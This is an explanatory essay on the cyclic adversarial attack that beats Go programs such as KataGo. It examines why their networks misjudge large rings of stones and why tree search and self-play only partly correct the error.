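Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. They cannot have done this by memorising one network's reactions, as the adversary seems to have done in part. They worked from an idea that a person can state in a sentence, and it was enough to find new losing positions in programs trained by different teams. The error therefore affects a recognisable class of groups, whatever its cause. The commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* adds that most humans carry out the attack less reliably than the adversary does against its usual victim, because they have had less practice at keeping a particular program from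 interfering. But once they are winning, they almost always shut off every way out, including those the program has shown no sign of using.

### What beating KataGo takes without the attack

A match in July 2026 shows how strong KataGo is when nobody uses the attack. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it in Seoul and received two handicap stones in each. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and the organisers stopped it from calculating during Shin's turns.

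Shin lost the first game heavily, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Many in the Go world had expected him to lose the match and would have counted a single win as a success, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which relies on the Korean news agency Yonhap.

Shin seems to have won his two games without the cyclic attack. Neither report describes the capture of a ring. In the second game he chose an opening that settles much of the board early, which leaves KataGo less room to catch up. In the third he avoided complicated fights and took territory, as he had planned. 羊城晚报 estimates that the two handicap stones were worth about 17 points at the start of the second game, and 观察者网 puts Shin's lead at the start of the third at 18.5. On these figures KataGo made up about 12 points in one game and 7 in the other, and Shin won because his starting lead was larger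 than those gains.

羊城晚报 also explains why strong players avoid fighting a program like this. When the program leaves an unsettled group undefended, they can be almost certain that it has an answer ready, and this affects their nerves and their choice of strategy. Their inference is sensible for most groups but wrong for a surrounded ring. Respect for the program's reading may partly explain why nobody exploited the weakness before 2022.

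The best human player needed two extra stones and a large time advantage, while an amateur who knew about the rings could give a KataGo program nine stones and still win. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Pelrine played a different version of the program more than three years earlier, and KataGo's training has included positions from the cyclic attack since December 2022.

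## Why do the networks misjudge groups that form a ring?

Wu, who created KataGo, gives the most detailed explanation. Convolutional networks like the 2022 KataGo network combine information from neighbouring points, and Wu suspects that this leads them to count a group's liberties by a method that works on nearly every shape but fails on large rings. Such rings are also so rare in the training games that the failure does the network very little harm. Several findings support this explanation, but researchers have since found the same error in a network of a different design, so convolutions cannot be the whole cause.

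### Counting along a chain of stones

A convolutional layer calculates new values for each point from the previous layer's values at that point and the eight points around it. Information therefore moves one point per layer, so it must pass through many layers to link two distant stones, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. Each layer has its own weights, so the network has to learn every step separately. KataGo's networks also use global pooling, which sends summaries of the whole board to every point, but these summaries do not show which stones belong to the same group.

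Wu describes a counting method that a network like this could easily learn. Suppose a stone receives a count of three liberties from its neighbour to the east and has one liberty of its own to the north. It then passes a count of four to its neighbour to the west. Another count travels from west to east in the same way. Once both counts have crossed the group, each stone can add the two it received to its own liberties. The method also works if the group has branches, because only one path connects any two stones, so each liberty arrives once.

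In a ring the counts come back to where they started. A toy example shows the effect. Take 12 stones, numbered in order, and three liberties, one each at stones 2, 6 and 9. If $\ell_j$ is the number of liberties at stone $j$, the count that has reached stone $i$ from the lower-numbered side after $t$ steps is

$$c_i(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \ell_{i-k}$$

On an open line this sum stops at stone 1. In a ring, stone 12 comes before stone 1, so the sum continues, and after 12 steps it starts to include the same stones again. Stone 4 has no liberties of its own, so its total is the sum of the counts from its two sides:

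| Steps | Stone 4 in an open line | Stone 4 in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 12 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 24 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

In the open line, the total settles at the correct 3. In the ring, the count in each direction reaches 6 after 24 steps, so the group seems to have four times its real number of liberties. Stopping after six steps would have given the right answer for the ring, but it would not work in general, because the liberty at stone 9 of the open line takes eight steps to reach stone 1. The 2022 KataGo network has 40 blocks of layers, enough for a count to go twice around the 16-stone ring shown in the previous section.

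Nobody has shown that KataGo computes this sum, and the example leaves out a lot. For instance, one liberty in a real position often touches two stones of the same group, so a plain sum would count it twice even when the stones form an open line.

To count correctly on a ring, a network has to track where each part of the count came from. The most direct way would be to label every point separately, but the board has 361 points, and each layer of the 2022 network has only 256 channels (a channel is one map of values covering the board). More compact methods may exist. Wu expects that any correct method would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, and that rings are too rare to make this worthwhile. Small rings don't cause this problem, because a few layers can take in all the stones around a one-point eye, such shapes appear constantly, and the network has to recognise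 them anyway to find eyes.

### Effective liberties and eyes

The simplest version of this explanation, that the network miscounts literal liberties, is doubtful because KataGo's inputs already mark the groups that have one, two or three liberties. Wang and colleagues describe these marks as a remedy for earlier mistakes in counting. The ring in the previous section's diagram has one liberty, so the network would receive that fact directly.

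However, strong players count how many moves the opponent would really need to capture a group, and Wu points out that this is the number that matters in a fight. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye, and the opponent cannot safely fill the other without first making a connecting move. Capturing the group then takes three moves, not two. The number can also depend on a ko, or on which enemy group is on the other side of the race. The inputs do not contain this number, so the network has to estimate it, and the estimate could go wrong on a ring even when the literal liberty count is available.

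Wu thinks that networks also overcount eyes, and that this would mislead them more than overcounting liberties. In the training data, groups with two, three or four eyes are almost always alive, whatever surrounds them. If the network adds part of an eye again on each trip around the ring, it soon counts two eyes and treats the group as safe. Having many liberties is a less reliable sign of safety, because a surrounded group with ten liberties and no eyes still dies if every group around it has two eyes. Networks might therefore differ in how they react to an inflated liberty count, but they should all react alike to an inflated eye count. Wu's informal tests suggested that the networks do misjudge eyes on rings, and he advised researchers looking for the mechanism to start there. An overcount of eyes would also fit with victims staying almost certain of winning after the ring can no longer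 be saved.

Wu was over 70% confident in the outline of the explanation, that the networks misjudge rings mainly because of how convolutional networks pass information and because rings are scarce in the data. He allowed that the details could be wrong.

### What happens when someone breaks the ring

One reader objected that a miscount of liberties could not fully explain the error, because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has interior liberties. Wu drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that if the network handles interior liberties well in other groups but consistently fails when there is a large ring, the ring must be what matters.

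He had also tested this by editing positions from the adversary's games. In many of them, the misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the inner group remained surrounded, since two separate chains of black stones can enclose a white group. It made no difference whether most of the surrounding group's liberties were outside or shared with the inner group.

Wang and colleagues made similar comparisons with even smaller changes. In a position they built by hand, they opened or closed a ring by swapping the colours of two adjacent stones. The score, the status and liberties of every group, and the best next moves stayed the same. In a position from a game that one of them played against KataGo, they changed the colour of a single stone, which affected the score by at most one point. The ring was dead in both positions. Many KataGo checkpoints, run without search, still evaluated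 the closed and open versions very differently.

These results show that closing the ring changes the network's evaluation, so the network can detect a large ring. Something in it responds to the closed ring and makes the group look safer than it is.

Wu's edits do not show that the cause is double counting. The network could also have learned that closed loops usually live, because a group that encloses a large area in an ordinary game tends to have room for eyes. The edits count against one version of this idea, in which being enclosed makes the inner stones look dead, because the error went away while those stones stayed enclosed. But a learned association between unbroken loops and life would predict the same results as double counting. A ring with no eyes, surrounded by living groups, could distinguish the two explanations. Double counting would still give zero eyes, but the association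 would make the ring look safe. Neither Wu nor Wang and colleagues report this comparison.

Double counting would be a general procedure with one false assumption, that groups do not loop back on themselves. It would produce incorrect information about the group, which the rest of the network could then use correctly, much as the objective reading supposes. A simple association between loops and life would fit the pattern reading better.

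Two further observations do not fit Wu's explanation neatly. In the game that Pelrine annotated, the ring still lacked a stone when the victim misjudged it, and a count that travels only along connected stones would have stopped at the gap. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a later adversary whose victims also form rings with gaps. These rings contain bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap one point wide. If the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner can normally connect by playing on the other. Players treat two stones as connected if the opponent cannot separate them, and doing the same would help a network estimate how many moves a capture takes.

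The networks also misjudge large groups that do not form rings. Most of the huge groups that the cyclic adversary captured midway through its training were not rings. Wang and colleagues also list older cases in which programs failed to detect that a very large group was about to be captured, which an intermediate human would have seen. Leela Zero, for instance, sometimes failed to detect that a large group was down to its last liberty. Wu took this as a sign that the networks had learned many rules of thumb for counting liberties that almost always work, rather than a correct general method.

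These failures support the idea that counting over long distances is fragile, but they also suggest that shapes other than rings cause trouble. Those other shapes did less damage in games. At that stage of its training, the adversary still won almost no games against a victim with 4,096 visits.

### How rarely rings occur in training

Wu estimates that large rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, not counting rings that are safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the news in the Go world. A counting method that fails on such rings would therefore work in more than 99.9% of games.

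Under the loss function from the first section, rare errors about rings add little to the average loss, so training does little to correct them. When the value head gives the eventual loser a 99% chance of winning, the value term is about 6.9. If it made this error in every position of 0.1% of games, the average term would rise by about 0.007. A network that always predicted 50% would have an average term of about 1.04. Almost any small improvement in common positions would reduce the loss more than learning to judge rings.

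The examples may not be so few in absolute numbers. KataGo had played about 57 million training games by 2022, and 0.1% of those is 57,000. Human players need far fewer examples to understand that an opponent can capture a ring. But a vulnerable ring that neither side captures counts for its owner, so the training data records it as safe. The informative games are those in which one side captures the ring, perhaps by accident, and these must be rarer still.

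Wu's figure is a rough estimate, and rings may be more or less common in human professional games than in self-play. KataGo's training gives the estimate some indirect support. After the training run was changed to start a few tenths of a percent of its games from ring positions, many of KataGo's predictions about rings changed dramatically within two months. Wu infers that rings must have been much rarer than that before the change.

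### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for where in the network a ring begins to make a difference. They gave the network pairs of positions, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken or incomplete one, and compared the activations, the values that each layer computes. Besides the two positions with dead rings described above, they used one in which the ring was alive and its owner was winning. A control pair differed by a similarly small change, but the ring was broken in both positions.

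For the dead ring from the real game, the activations in layer 25 were fairly similar whether the ring was complete or broken. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out for the hand-built position and, more faintly, for the living ring. They did not stand out in the control pair, so not every small change to the stones causes the effect. Later training on ring positions also alters these channels.

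A few channels therefore respond to whether a ring is complete, but the study does not show what they compute. If they counted one group's liberties, the difference should appear mainly at that group's stones. It appears over the whole board, which looks more like a summary, such as which player is ahead. The sign of the activations also depends on whose turn it is, as it would if they summarized the position from the mover's point of view. If the channels do hold such a summary, they might only register the result of a misjudgement made earlier in the network. The channels also changed for the living ring, which is some evidence against this, because its owner was winning with or without the gap and a record of the likely winner should hardly have changed.

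Wang and colleagues say the problem may start before layer 26. When they compared the 2022 network with a later checkpoint that had trained on rings, the two diverged gradually after about layer 11 and clearly around layers 21 and 22. The researchers also did not test whether altering the channels would change the evaluation, so the misjudgement might persist even if these channels behaved normally.

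The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes double counting. In the discussion of Wu's explanation, a researcher who had worked on Leela Zero's network mentioned a team that had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but had made little progress.

### A transformer trained by self-play

If convolutions cause the error, a strong network without them should judge rings better. But when Wu proposed his explanation, he said he had no idea whether a transformer would have less trouble.

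Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer to test whether the mistakes come from passing information between neighbouring points. The transformer divides the board into patches of two by two points. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each patch draw directly on any other patch, so information doesn't have to pass from neighbour to neighbour. The network had the same inputs and output heads as KataGo. It learned only from self-play games by transformers, starting with a 4-layer network and moving to 8 and then 16 layers. The researchers did not have the specially chosen rare positions from which KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games, so nobody had added rings to the transformer's training.

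Training the transformer took 563 GPU-days, about 4% of what the 2022 KataGo network needed. The researchers estimate that, with 65,536 visits per move, it plays slightly above the highest rating any human has reached. It won two of three games against professionals. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, it lost the other after making a mistake in the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner opening. KataGo's developers had corrected the same weakness with hand-made training positions. In the rematch, the professional agreed to avoid the opening, and the transformer won by 4 points.

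The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training against it, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. In one sample game, the transformer completed its ring at move 248 and captured the stones inside it at move 255. The adversary then played back into the empty space and built a new inner group. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack, without a computer's help.

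Tseng and colleagues argue that if the networks misjudged rings because 16 layers are too few to analyse the whole board, the problem should shrink on smaller boards, where a ring spans less distance. The adversary still won often on 13-by-13 boards. The researchers also built an 11-by-11 position with a ring that the transformer misjudged at 512 visits. They chose this single position because it produces an error, but it shows that the network can fail on a ring with few points to connect. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

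They conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the vulnerability. The experiment shows that a network can develop it without convolutions, but it does not rule out every form of double counting. Though attention gives each patch access to the whole board, whether two stones belong to the same group still depends on the chain of stones between them, which a transformer has to work out over several layers. It might do so by merging counts from neighbouring stretches of a group. If each layer doubled the stretch covered, four layers would cover 16 stones, and on a ring of 12 some stones would be counted twice. Nobody has shown that the transformer works this way, so this shows only that the error Wu describes could arise without convolutions.

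Convolutions may still make the problem somewhat worse. Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network by the same method for comparison. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this network, so it was not exploiting a weakness found only in transformers. Both kinds of network became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger, but the convolutional one did so at a lower level of play. The researchers therefore say that transformers may be marginally more robust at a given strength.

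The way the vulnerability returned during training also suggests that it comes from the data. Each larger transformer started with random weights and first learned from the smaller one's games. The vulnerability dropped at each change of network, as expected of an untrained network, then rose quickly during this first stage.

### A hybrid trained on human games

All the programs that had lost to cyclic attacks learned through self-play or something close to it. Tseng and colleagues name this as a likely remaining cause, because a program trained this way only faces opponents that share its errors.

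An experiment by Ju and colleagues makes self-play look less essential, although they designed it to compare network architectures. They trained two ten-block networks, without self-play, on one million games between strong human players on the server Tygem. One network was purely convolutional, and the other, ResTNet, interleaved three transformer blocks with seven convolutional blocks.

Ju and colleagues tested both on 24 games that contained rings built by the cyclic adversary. Near the end of each game, an added output predicted who would own the ring's stones, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. They measured the squared difference between the prediction and the true owner, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and 4 for a completely confident wrong one. A prediction of 0, which favours neither player, always gives a squared difference of 1.

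The convolutional network's average error was 2.58, which is worse than if it had given both players equal odds of owning the group. In 11 of the 24 games its error was above 3.5, which means it predicted the wrong owner with near certainty. ResTNet's average error was much lower, at 1.07, but that is only about as good as giving both players equal odds, and its error was still above 1 in 11 games.

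The researchers then had each network play the cyclic adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring, 30 times from each. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of its games and ResTNet lost 23.91%, with ResTNet losing less often from every position. Errors about ownership do not explain all of the convolutional network's losses. In three games it identified the ring's owner almost perfectly, yet it lost between 67% and 93% of the time from the openings numbered the same as those games. The ownership test came near the end of the game, when the ring's fate was settled, while playing from the opening required the network to detect the danger earlier and find the right moves.

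The convolutional network learned from human players, who do not share KataGo's blind spot, and still got most of the rings wrong, so the error can arise without self-play. Rings were rare in both the human games and self-play. If Wu's estimate holds for the human games, fewer than 1,000 of the million contained a large ring in danger.

This argument is limited because the two networks were much smaller than KataGo's and had far less training, so some of their errors may come from general weakness. Self-play may also matter more in a long training run. Fifty-seven million games between people who know how to capture rings might have taught a network to judge them, while the same number of self-play games can keep reinforcing the error. In the discussion of Wu's explanation, Tony Wang asked whether convolutional networks or self-play training caused the fault, and another commenter answered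 that it could be both. The network's design can make the correct judgement hard to learn, and self-play can fail to supply the games needed to learn it.

The comparison between the two networks is better evidence that design matters, because both learned from the same games. The transformer blocks also helped with ladders, in which the outcome of a long chase can depend on stones at the far side of the board. Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small additional output to predict whether the fleeing stones would escape. The predictions were right 59% of the time with the convolutional network and 80% with ResTNet. Attention seems to help in general with using information from distant parts of the board.

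But ResTNet was also the stronger player, which may explain some of its better results against the adversary. It won 60.9% of its games against a set of small KataGo networks, while the convolutional network won 53.6%. No one trained an adversary specifically against ResTNet, either. The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against Tseng and colleagues' transformer at first, but beat it consistently after further training. Those games began from an empty board, so the percentages are not directly comparable with ResTNet's. ResTNet's 23.91% therefore measures its performance against an attack designed for another network, and a new attack could do much better. Ju and colleagues expect that self-play would make their design even more robust, but they did not test this on the full board.

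A pure transformer may also be a poor way to use attention in Go. On 9-by-9 boards, Ju and colleagues found that a network made only of transformer blocks won 39.85% of games against KataGo networks, compared with 54.6% for a purely convolutional network and 60.8% for the best mixture. They attribute this to the importance of local patterns, which convolutions capture well. In Tseng and colleagues' experiment, the small convolutional network also learned faster than the early transformers. A network that combines convolutions and transformer blocks might judge rings better than either alone, but so far the evidence for this comes from one pair of small networks.

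### KataGo's change to transformers

KataGo's new networks could provide a much stronger test. In August 2026 the project released transformer networks, which it describes as generally much stronger than the older design for the same amount of computation. AI Sensei, a service that uses KataGo to analyse players' games, switched to the strongest of them and reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights with the same amount of search. The service does not mention rings, and there seems to be no published test of the new networks on ring positions or against a cyclic adversary.

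Even if the transformers did well on rings, it would be hard to attribute this to their design. KataGo's training has included ring positions since December 2022, so networks of any design could have learned to judge them from this data. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train a transformer network without those positions, then train an adversary to beat it.

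## Why does tree search repair the error only in part?

In serious games, KataGo searches before every move. Search should be able to correct the misjudgement of rings because it plays out moves under the exact rules. In the earlier ring diagram, White can capture sixteen stones with one move. A search that tries this move removes the stones and then evaluates a board without a ring. More search makes the cyclic attack less effective, but it helps far less than it would against an ordinary opponent.

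### Results at different levels of search

Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary, at 600 visits per move, against the 2022 KataGo network at several levels of search:

| Victim's visits per move | Patch against early passing | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | no | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
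| 1,000,000 | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | no | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits the adversary does slightly better without the patch, so it does not depend on any odd behaviour that the patch causes. The last two rows are less precise because each covers only 50 games. The true win rate could be from about 69% to 91% at a million visits and from 58% to 84% at ten million. To finish these games in a reasonable time, the researchers also split the searches into parallel threads, 10 at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million. More threads tend to make the program weaker for a given number of visits.

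Searching ten million visits per move takes over an hour on a fast home computer. ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as many per move in its matches against professionals.

This much extra search would be decisive against an ordinary opponent. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Wang and colleagues estimate that an older KataGo network gains about 834 points when its search grows from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, with each doubling of visits adding roughly the same amount. If this trend continued from 4,096 visits to ten million, the victim would gain about 1,660 points, and an ordinary opponent who had won 97.3% of games would win about one in 400. The trend may weaken at such high visit counts, and the threads reduce strength somewhat, but neither is likely to explain a win rate of 72%.

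Later networks trained on ring positions also do better with more search. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a new adversary beat one of them in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

### How the search divides its visits

At its own turns, the victim's search uses the same selection rule as the adversary's, which programmers call PUCT. At a position $x$, it takes the move $c$ with the highest value of

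$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

The first term is the average evaluation after $c$, here on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The second is a bonus, scaled by $\alpha$, for moves with a high policy probability $\pi(c)$ that have received few of the position's visits.

A move without any visits has no average value yet, so KataGo starts it at the average value of the position before it, minus $\beta\sqrt{P}$, where $P$ is the total policy probability of the moves already in the tree and $\beta$ is a constant. So once the search has tried the moves the policy head prefers, every other move starts at a disadvantage.

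If all moves look equally good, they receive visits roughly in proportion to their policy probabilities, so a move with a probability of 5% gets 5% of the visits. Now suppose a move looks worse than the favourite by a gap $\Delta$. The search returns to it only when its bonus makes up for the gap. When the favourite has most of the visits, this gives approximately

$$1+S(c) \approx \frac{\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\sqrt{S(x)}}{\Delta}$$

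The number of visits to the weaker-looking move grows with the square root of the total, so making the search a hundred times larger gives that move only ten times as many visits.

### How the network's error gets into the search

The policy head influences which moves the search examines. A network that evaluates a ring as safe gives low probabilities to moves that attack or defend it, since those moves would gain nothing if the ring were safe. Suppose an untried move starts with a value 0.1 below the favourite's and $\alpha$ is 1. With a policy probability of 0.1%, the move gets its first visit after the position has had about 10,000 visits. With a probability of 0.01%, it takes about a million. The victim's defending move is also hard to find because the victim seems to be winning whatever it plays, so defending is rated no higher than the alternatives until the search shows that the alternatives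 lose.

The value head affects how the search scores each visit. A line that begins with an attack on the ring usually ends while the ring is still on the board, and the value head then rates the position as an almost certain win for the victim. The search therefore counts the visit as evidence that the attack is harmless, when the visit should have exposed the danger.

Wu describes how the two errors combine in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One Simple Trick*. If the network evaluates the position correctly soon after the key move, the search needs only a few visits to that move, and most of the computation happens before the first of them. But if several moves in a row have low policy probabilities, and the network still evaluates the position incorrectly after each, ten million visits might not be enough.

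A simplified case with invented numbers shows the scale of the problem. Suppose the attacker needs four moves to punish a careless move by the victim, the victim's replies are all forced, and the value head calls every position safe until the fourth move. If each of the attacker's moves gets 5% of the visits at its turn, then $0.05^4$ of them, or one in 160,000, reach the end of the line. If each move also looks 0.1 worse than the attacker's favourite, the square-root formula applies instead, and far fewer visits get through:

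| Visits left after the attacker's | 5% each, 10 million visits | 0.1 worse each, 10 million visits | 0.1 worse each, 1 billion visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| first move | 500,000 | 1,580 | 15,810 |
| second move | 25,000 | 19 | 62 |
| third move | 1,250 | 1 | 3 |
| fourth move | 62 | 0 | 0 |

Even the 62 visits in the first column change little at first. They add values of −1 to averages made up almost entirely of values near +1, which lowers the average of ten million evaluations by about 0.00001. The correction starts at the far end of the line of moves, where the search begins to prefer the winning attack, and moves back one position at a time. At each position the new results have to outweigh the old ones, so if there are already 1,000 evaluations of +1, it takes another 1,000 of −1 to bring the average to zero.

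A real search is less rigid than this. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and each move's share of the visits shifts as soon as the evaluations change. With unlimited visits the search would find the right move, but this case shows why a search can fail even with a large number of visits.

### Why the adversary gains nothing from searching more

The adversary's win rate falls for more than one reason. A victim that searches more may evaluate rings better, but it also behaves less like the victim that the adversary's search models. The adversary normally uses the S version of its search, which models a victim that does not search.

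Against a victim with 4,096 visits, the adversary does best with 128 to 600 visits of its own. Beyond 600, its win rate does not rise and may fall. An ordinary player benefits from looking further ahead because searching longer finds the opponent's better replies. When the adversary searches longer, it only works out in more detail how to beat a player who does not search. Small errors in its predictions also compound. If it predicted each reply correctly 90% of the time, a plan that depended on five replies would work 59% of the time. The S++ version predicts the policy head's choices more accurately but does no better, because it also leaves out the victim's search.

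Wang and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. With S++, it won less often as the victim searched more. With R, which runs the victim's own search to predict each reply, it won every game. R takes too much computation to test this way against victims that search very deeply, but prediction seems to matter there too. The final adversary won 82% of its games against a victim with a million visits, and would have won 92% if it had also won the five games in which it let a trapped victim escape.

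A victim that searches more may also build fewer rings without judging them any better. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who rarely eats poisonous mushrooms because they hate all mushrooms, even if they are bad at telling which ones are poisonous.

### How well the victim judges the decisive positions

To test the victim's judgement separately, Pelrine took ten games that a victim with 1,600 visits had lost to the earlier adversary, and picked out the last position in each from which the victim could still have won. The researchers then gave the victim more and more visits and recorded which move it ranked first. They did the same for six positions from other games, in which the adversary captured the ring only three moves after the victim's deciding mistake.

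| Visits | Ten positions: winning move | Ten positions: inconclusive | Ten positions: losing move | Six short traps: winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

An inconclusive move postpones the decision, usually with a threat the opponent must answer. The first row contains no winning moves because the researchers chose positions where the victim had gone wrong at that setting. The rest of the table shows a real improvement, though not a perfectly steady one. In one of the ten positions, the victim ranked a winning move first at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000, and a winning one again at 250,000.

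The short traps took a surprising amount of search. In the last of the six, the victim still missed the right move at a million visits and found it only at 2.5 million. With 170 legal moves at each turn, there are about 4.9 million three-move sequences, so in this position the network's guidance saved little search compared with trying them all.

The final adversary also learned to set deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against a victim using ten million visits, the victim made its deciding mistake an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, and never fewer than five. The average was 6.4 moves in the games at 1,600 visits. Some of this difference could arise because a victim with ten million visits escapes the shallower traps, which keeps those games out of the adversary's wins. Wang and colleagues think this effect is small because the adversary won about three quarters of its games at ten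 million visits.

They then took five positions from random games that the adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments.

A person who notices the danger doesn't have to look through these lines one by one. Another position that Wang and colleagues built by hand, this time without a ring, shows the difference. Black has several disconnected columns of stones, with two empty points between neighbouring columns. Whenever White plays one of the two points, Black only has to play the other. The columns eventually join and surround a large white group, which Black captures to win. This rule covers every order in which White might attack, but the search has to examine the different orders as separate lines. Playing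 against a copy of itself, KataGo loses 40% of games as Black from this position. The researchers suspect that it struggles because it has to answer correctly every time over a long sequence.

### Search traps in earlier research

Researchers studied similar failures of Monte Carlo tree search before programs combined it with deep neural networks. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, examined UCT, the selection rule from which PUCT developed. They defined a search trap as a position in which the opponent can force a win within a few moves, though the move leading into it may look harmless. An exhaustive search that looks $k+1$ moves ahead exposes a trap of level $k$.

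In their chess experiments, UCT detected level-3 traps but usually missed those of level 5 and above. Its estimate for such a position stayed above −0.15, when the correct value was −1, even after it had examined ten times as many positions as an exhaustive search needed. In one position with a level-7 trap, it valued the losing move at +0.004 and the move it rated highest at +0.011. UCT mostly searched promising lines that went deeper than the trap. Shallow traps are common in chess and appeared in roughly 12% of the sampled positions from grandmaster games after 47 moves, counting both players' moves.

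The cyclic attack creates a sudden loss on purpose by making one capture worth more than everything else on the board. Ramanujan and colleagues thought such traps were very unlikely in Go because territory decides the game, so sudden losses are rare. That may well be true of normal games. Exhaustive search, which works against chess traps, is not practical in Go. With 170 legal moves at each turn, looking six moves ahead means examining about 24 trillion sequences, and looking eight moves ahead means examining 29,000 times as many.

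A better evaluation function does not necessarily solve the problem. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports that even with a good one, UCT plays chess badly compared with a shallow exhaustive search. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) cites a 2007 result that, in the worst case, the time UCT needs to converge can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. It also constructs a family of artificial games in which searching more leads to worse decisions.

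Something similar happens to KataGo in some Go endgames. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used endgame problems that an exact solver can work out completely, in which White wins by half a point with perfect play. On 22 such problems, a strong KataGo network found a correct move 58% of the time without search and 74% with 100 visits. As the limit increased to 102,400 visits, the success rate rose and then fell. In one problem, nearly all visits after the first 25,600 went to a losing move. In another, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. Husna and Müller found that KataGo could not tell winning moves from losing ones in this second problem because it rated both highly.

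A mistake in these endgames loses half a point, while a mistake against a cyclic attack loses a hundred or more. In both cases, extra visits help only if some of the evaluations they add are right. Wu explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that search fixes the blind spot behind a later exploit, the gift attack, more easily than the misjudgement of rings because that blind spot is only two or three moves deep.

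### Why self-play does not correct the error

Learning from the search improves the policy head only where the search plays better than the network alone. In the volunteer run that produced the 2022 KataGo network, a full self-play search used about 1,500 visits, according to a message from Wu that Wang and colleagues quote. That is close to the 1,600 visits at which the victim chose a losing move in all ten of Pelrine's positions. Pelrine picked those positions from lost games, so they don't show how often such searches fail. But when a search does fail in self-play, the policy target records the wrong move, and training raises the probability the network assigns to it.

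The formula shows how an attacking move can disappear. Suppose a move has a policy probability of 5% and looks 0.1 worse than the favourite, again with $\alpha$ equal to 1. It gets about 1% of the visits in a 1,500-visit search. That share becomes its policy target, so training lowers its probability and the next search visits it even less. If the move looks exactly as good as the others, it gets 5% of the visits and training leaves its probability unchanged. During self-play, KataGo forces some extra visits to unlikely moves so that it can discover good ones. But if the move only begins a long attack, those visits may all end in positions that the value head still rates as safe.

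The value head can break out of this cycle because it learns from the results of games, but only if someone captures a ring in those games. Wu estimates that large vulnerable rings hardly ever arise naturally. Their rarity matters more than their complexity. In *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu says that large capturing races can also be hard for programs, though he doesn't think that is what goes wrong with rings. Ordinary races also have an enormous number of variations, but self-play explores them reasonably well because they occur all the time.

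In the discussion *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One Simple Trick*, Wu describes how KataGo's networks learned one position after training began to include ring positions. White can kill a ring that has a fairly large eye, but the policy head began to pick up the first move only at around the 22nd network trained with such positions. Wu presumes that the networks first had to learn the later steps, including that White should keep filling liberties, should play back into the eye after Black captures three stones, and can kill the group throughout. Once the network judged those later positions correctly, a few visits were enough to show that the first move was good, and the policy head could learn it from the search. The newest network found the move after about 500 visits, while the previous one needed about 5,000.

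The correction therefore works backwards from the capture. It barely begins in ordinary self-play, because rings are rare and the program seldom plays the moves that would capture one.

### When the search reaches a result that the rules decide

A small amount of search largely stopped the earlier passing exploit. Using S and 200 visits, the passing adversary won all 160 games when the unpatched 2022 KataGo network played without search. Its win rate fell to 15% when the victim used 8 visits, and it could no longer win when the victim used 32 or more. Even with R, its win rate fell from 88% at 8 victim visits to 8% at 16.

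A search only two moves deep can reach the two passes that end the game. The engine then counts the board, and the value head's near-certainty of winning has no effect on the count.

A ring is much harder to resolve this way, because the final count is too many moves away for the search to reach. Reaching the capture would be enough, because the engine then removes the ring and the network evaluates a more familiar kind of board. But the capture typically comes six to eight moves after the mistake, and the search has to rely on the network at every position in between.

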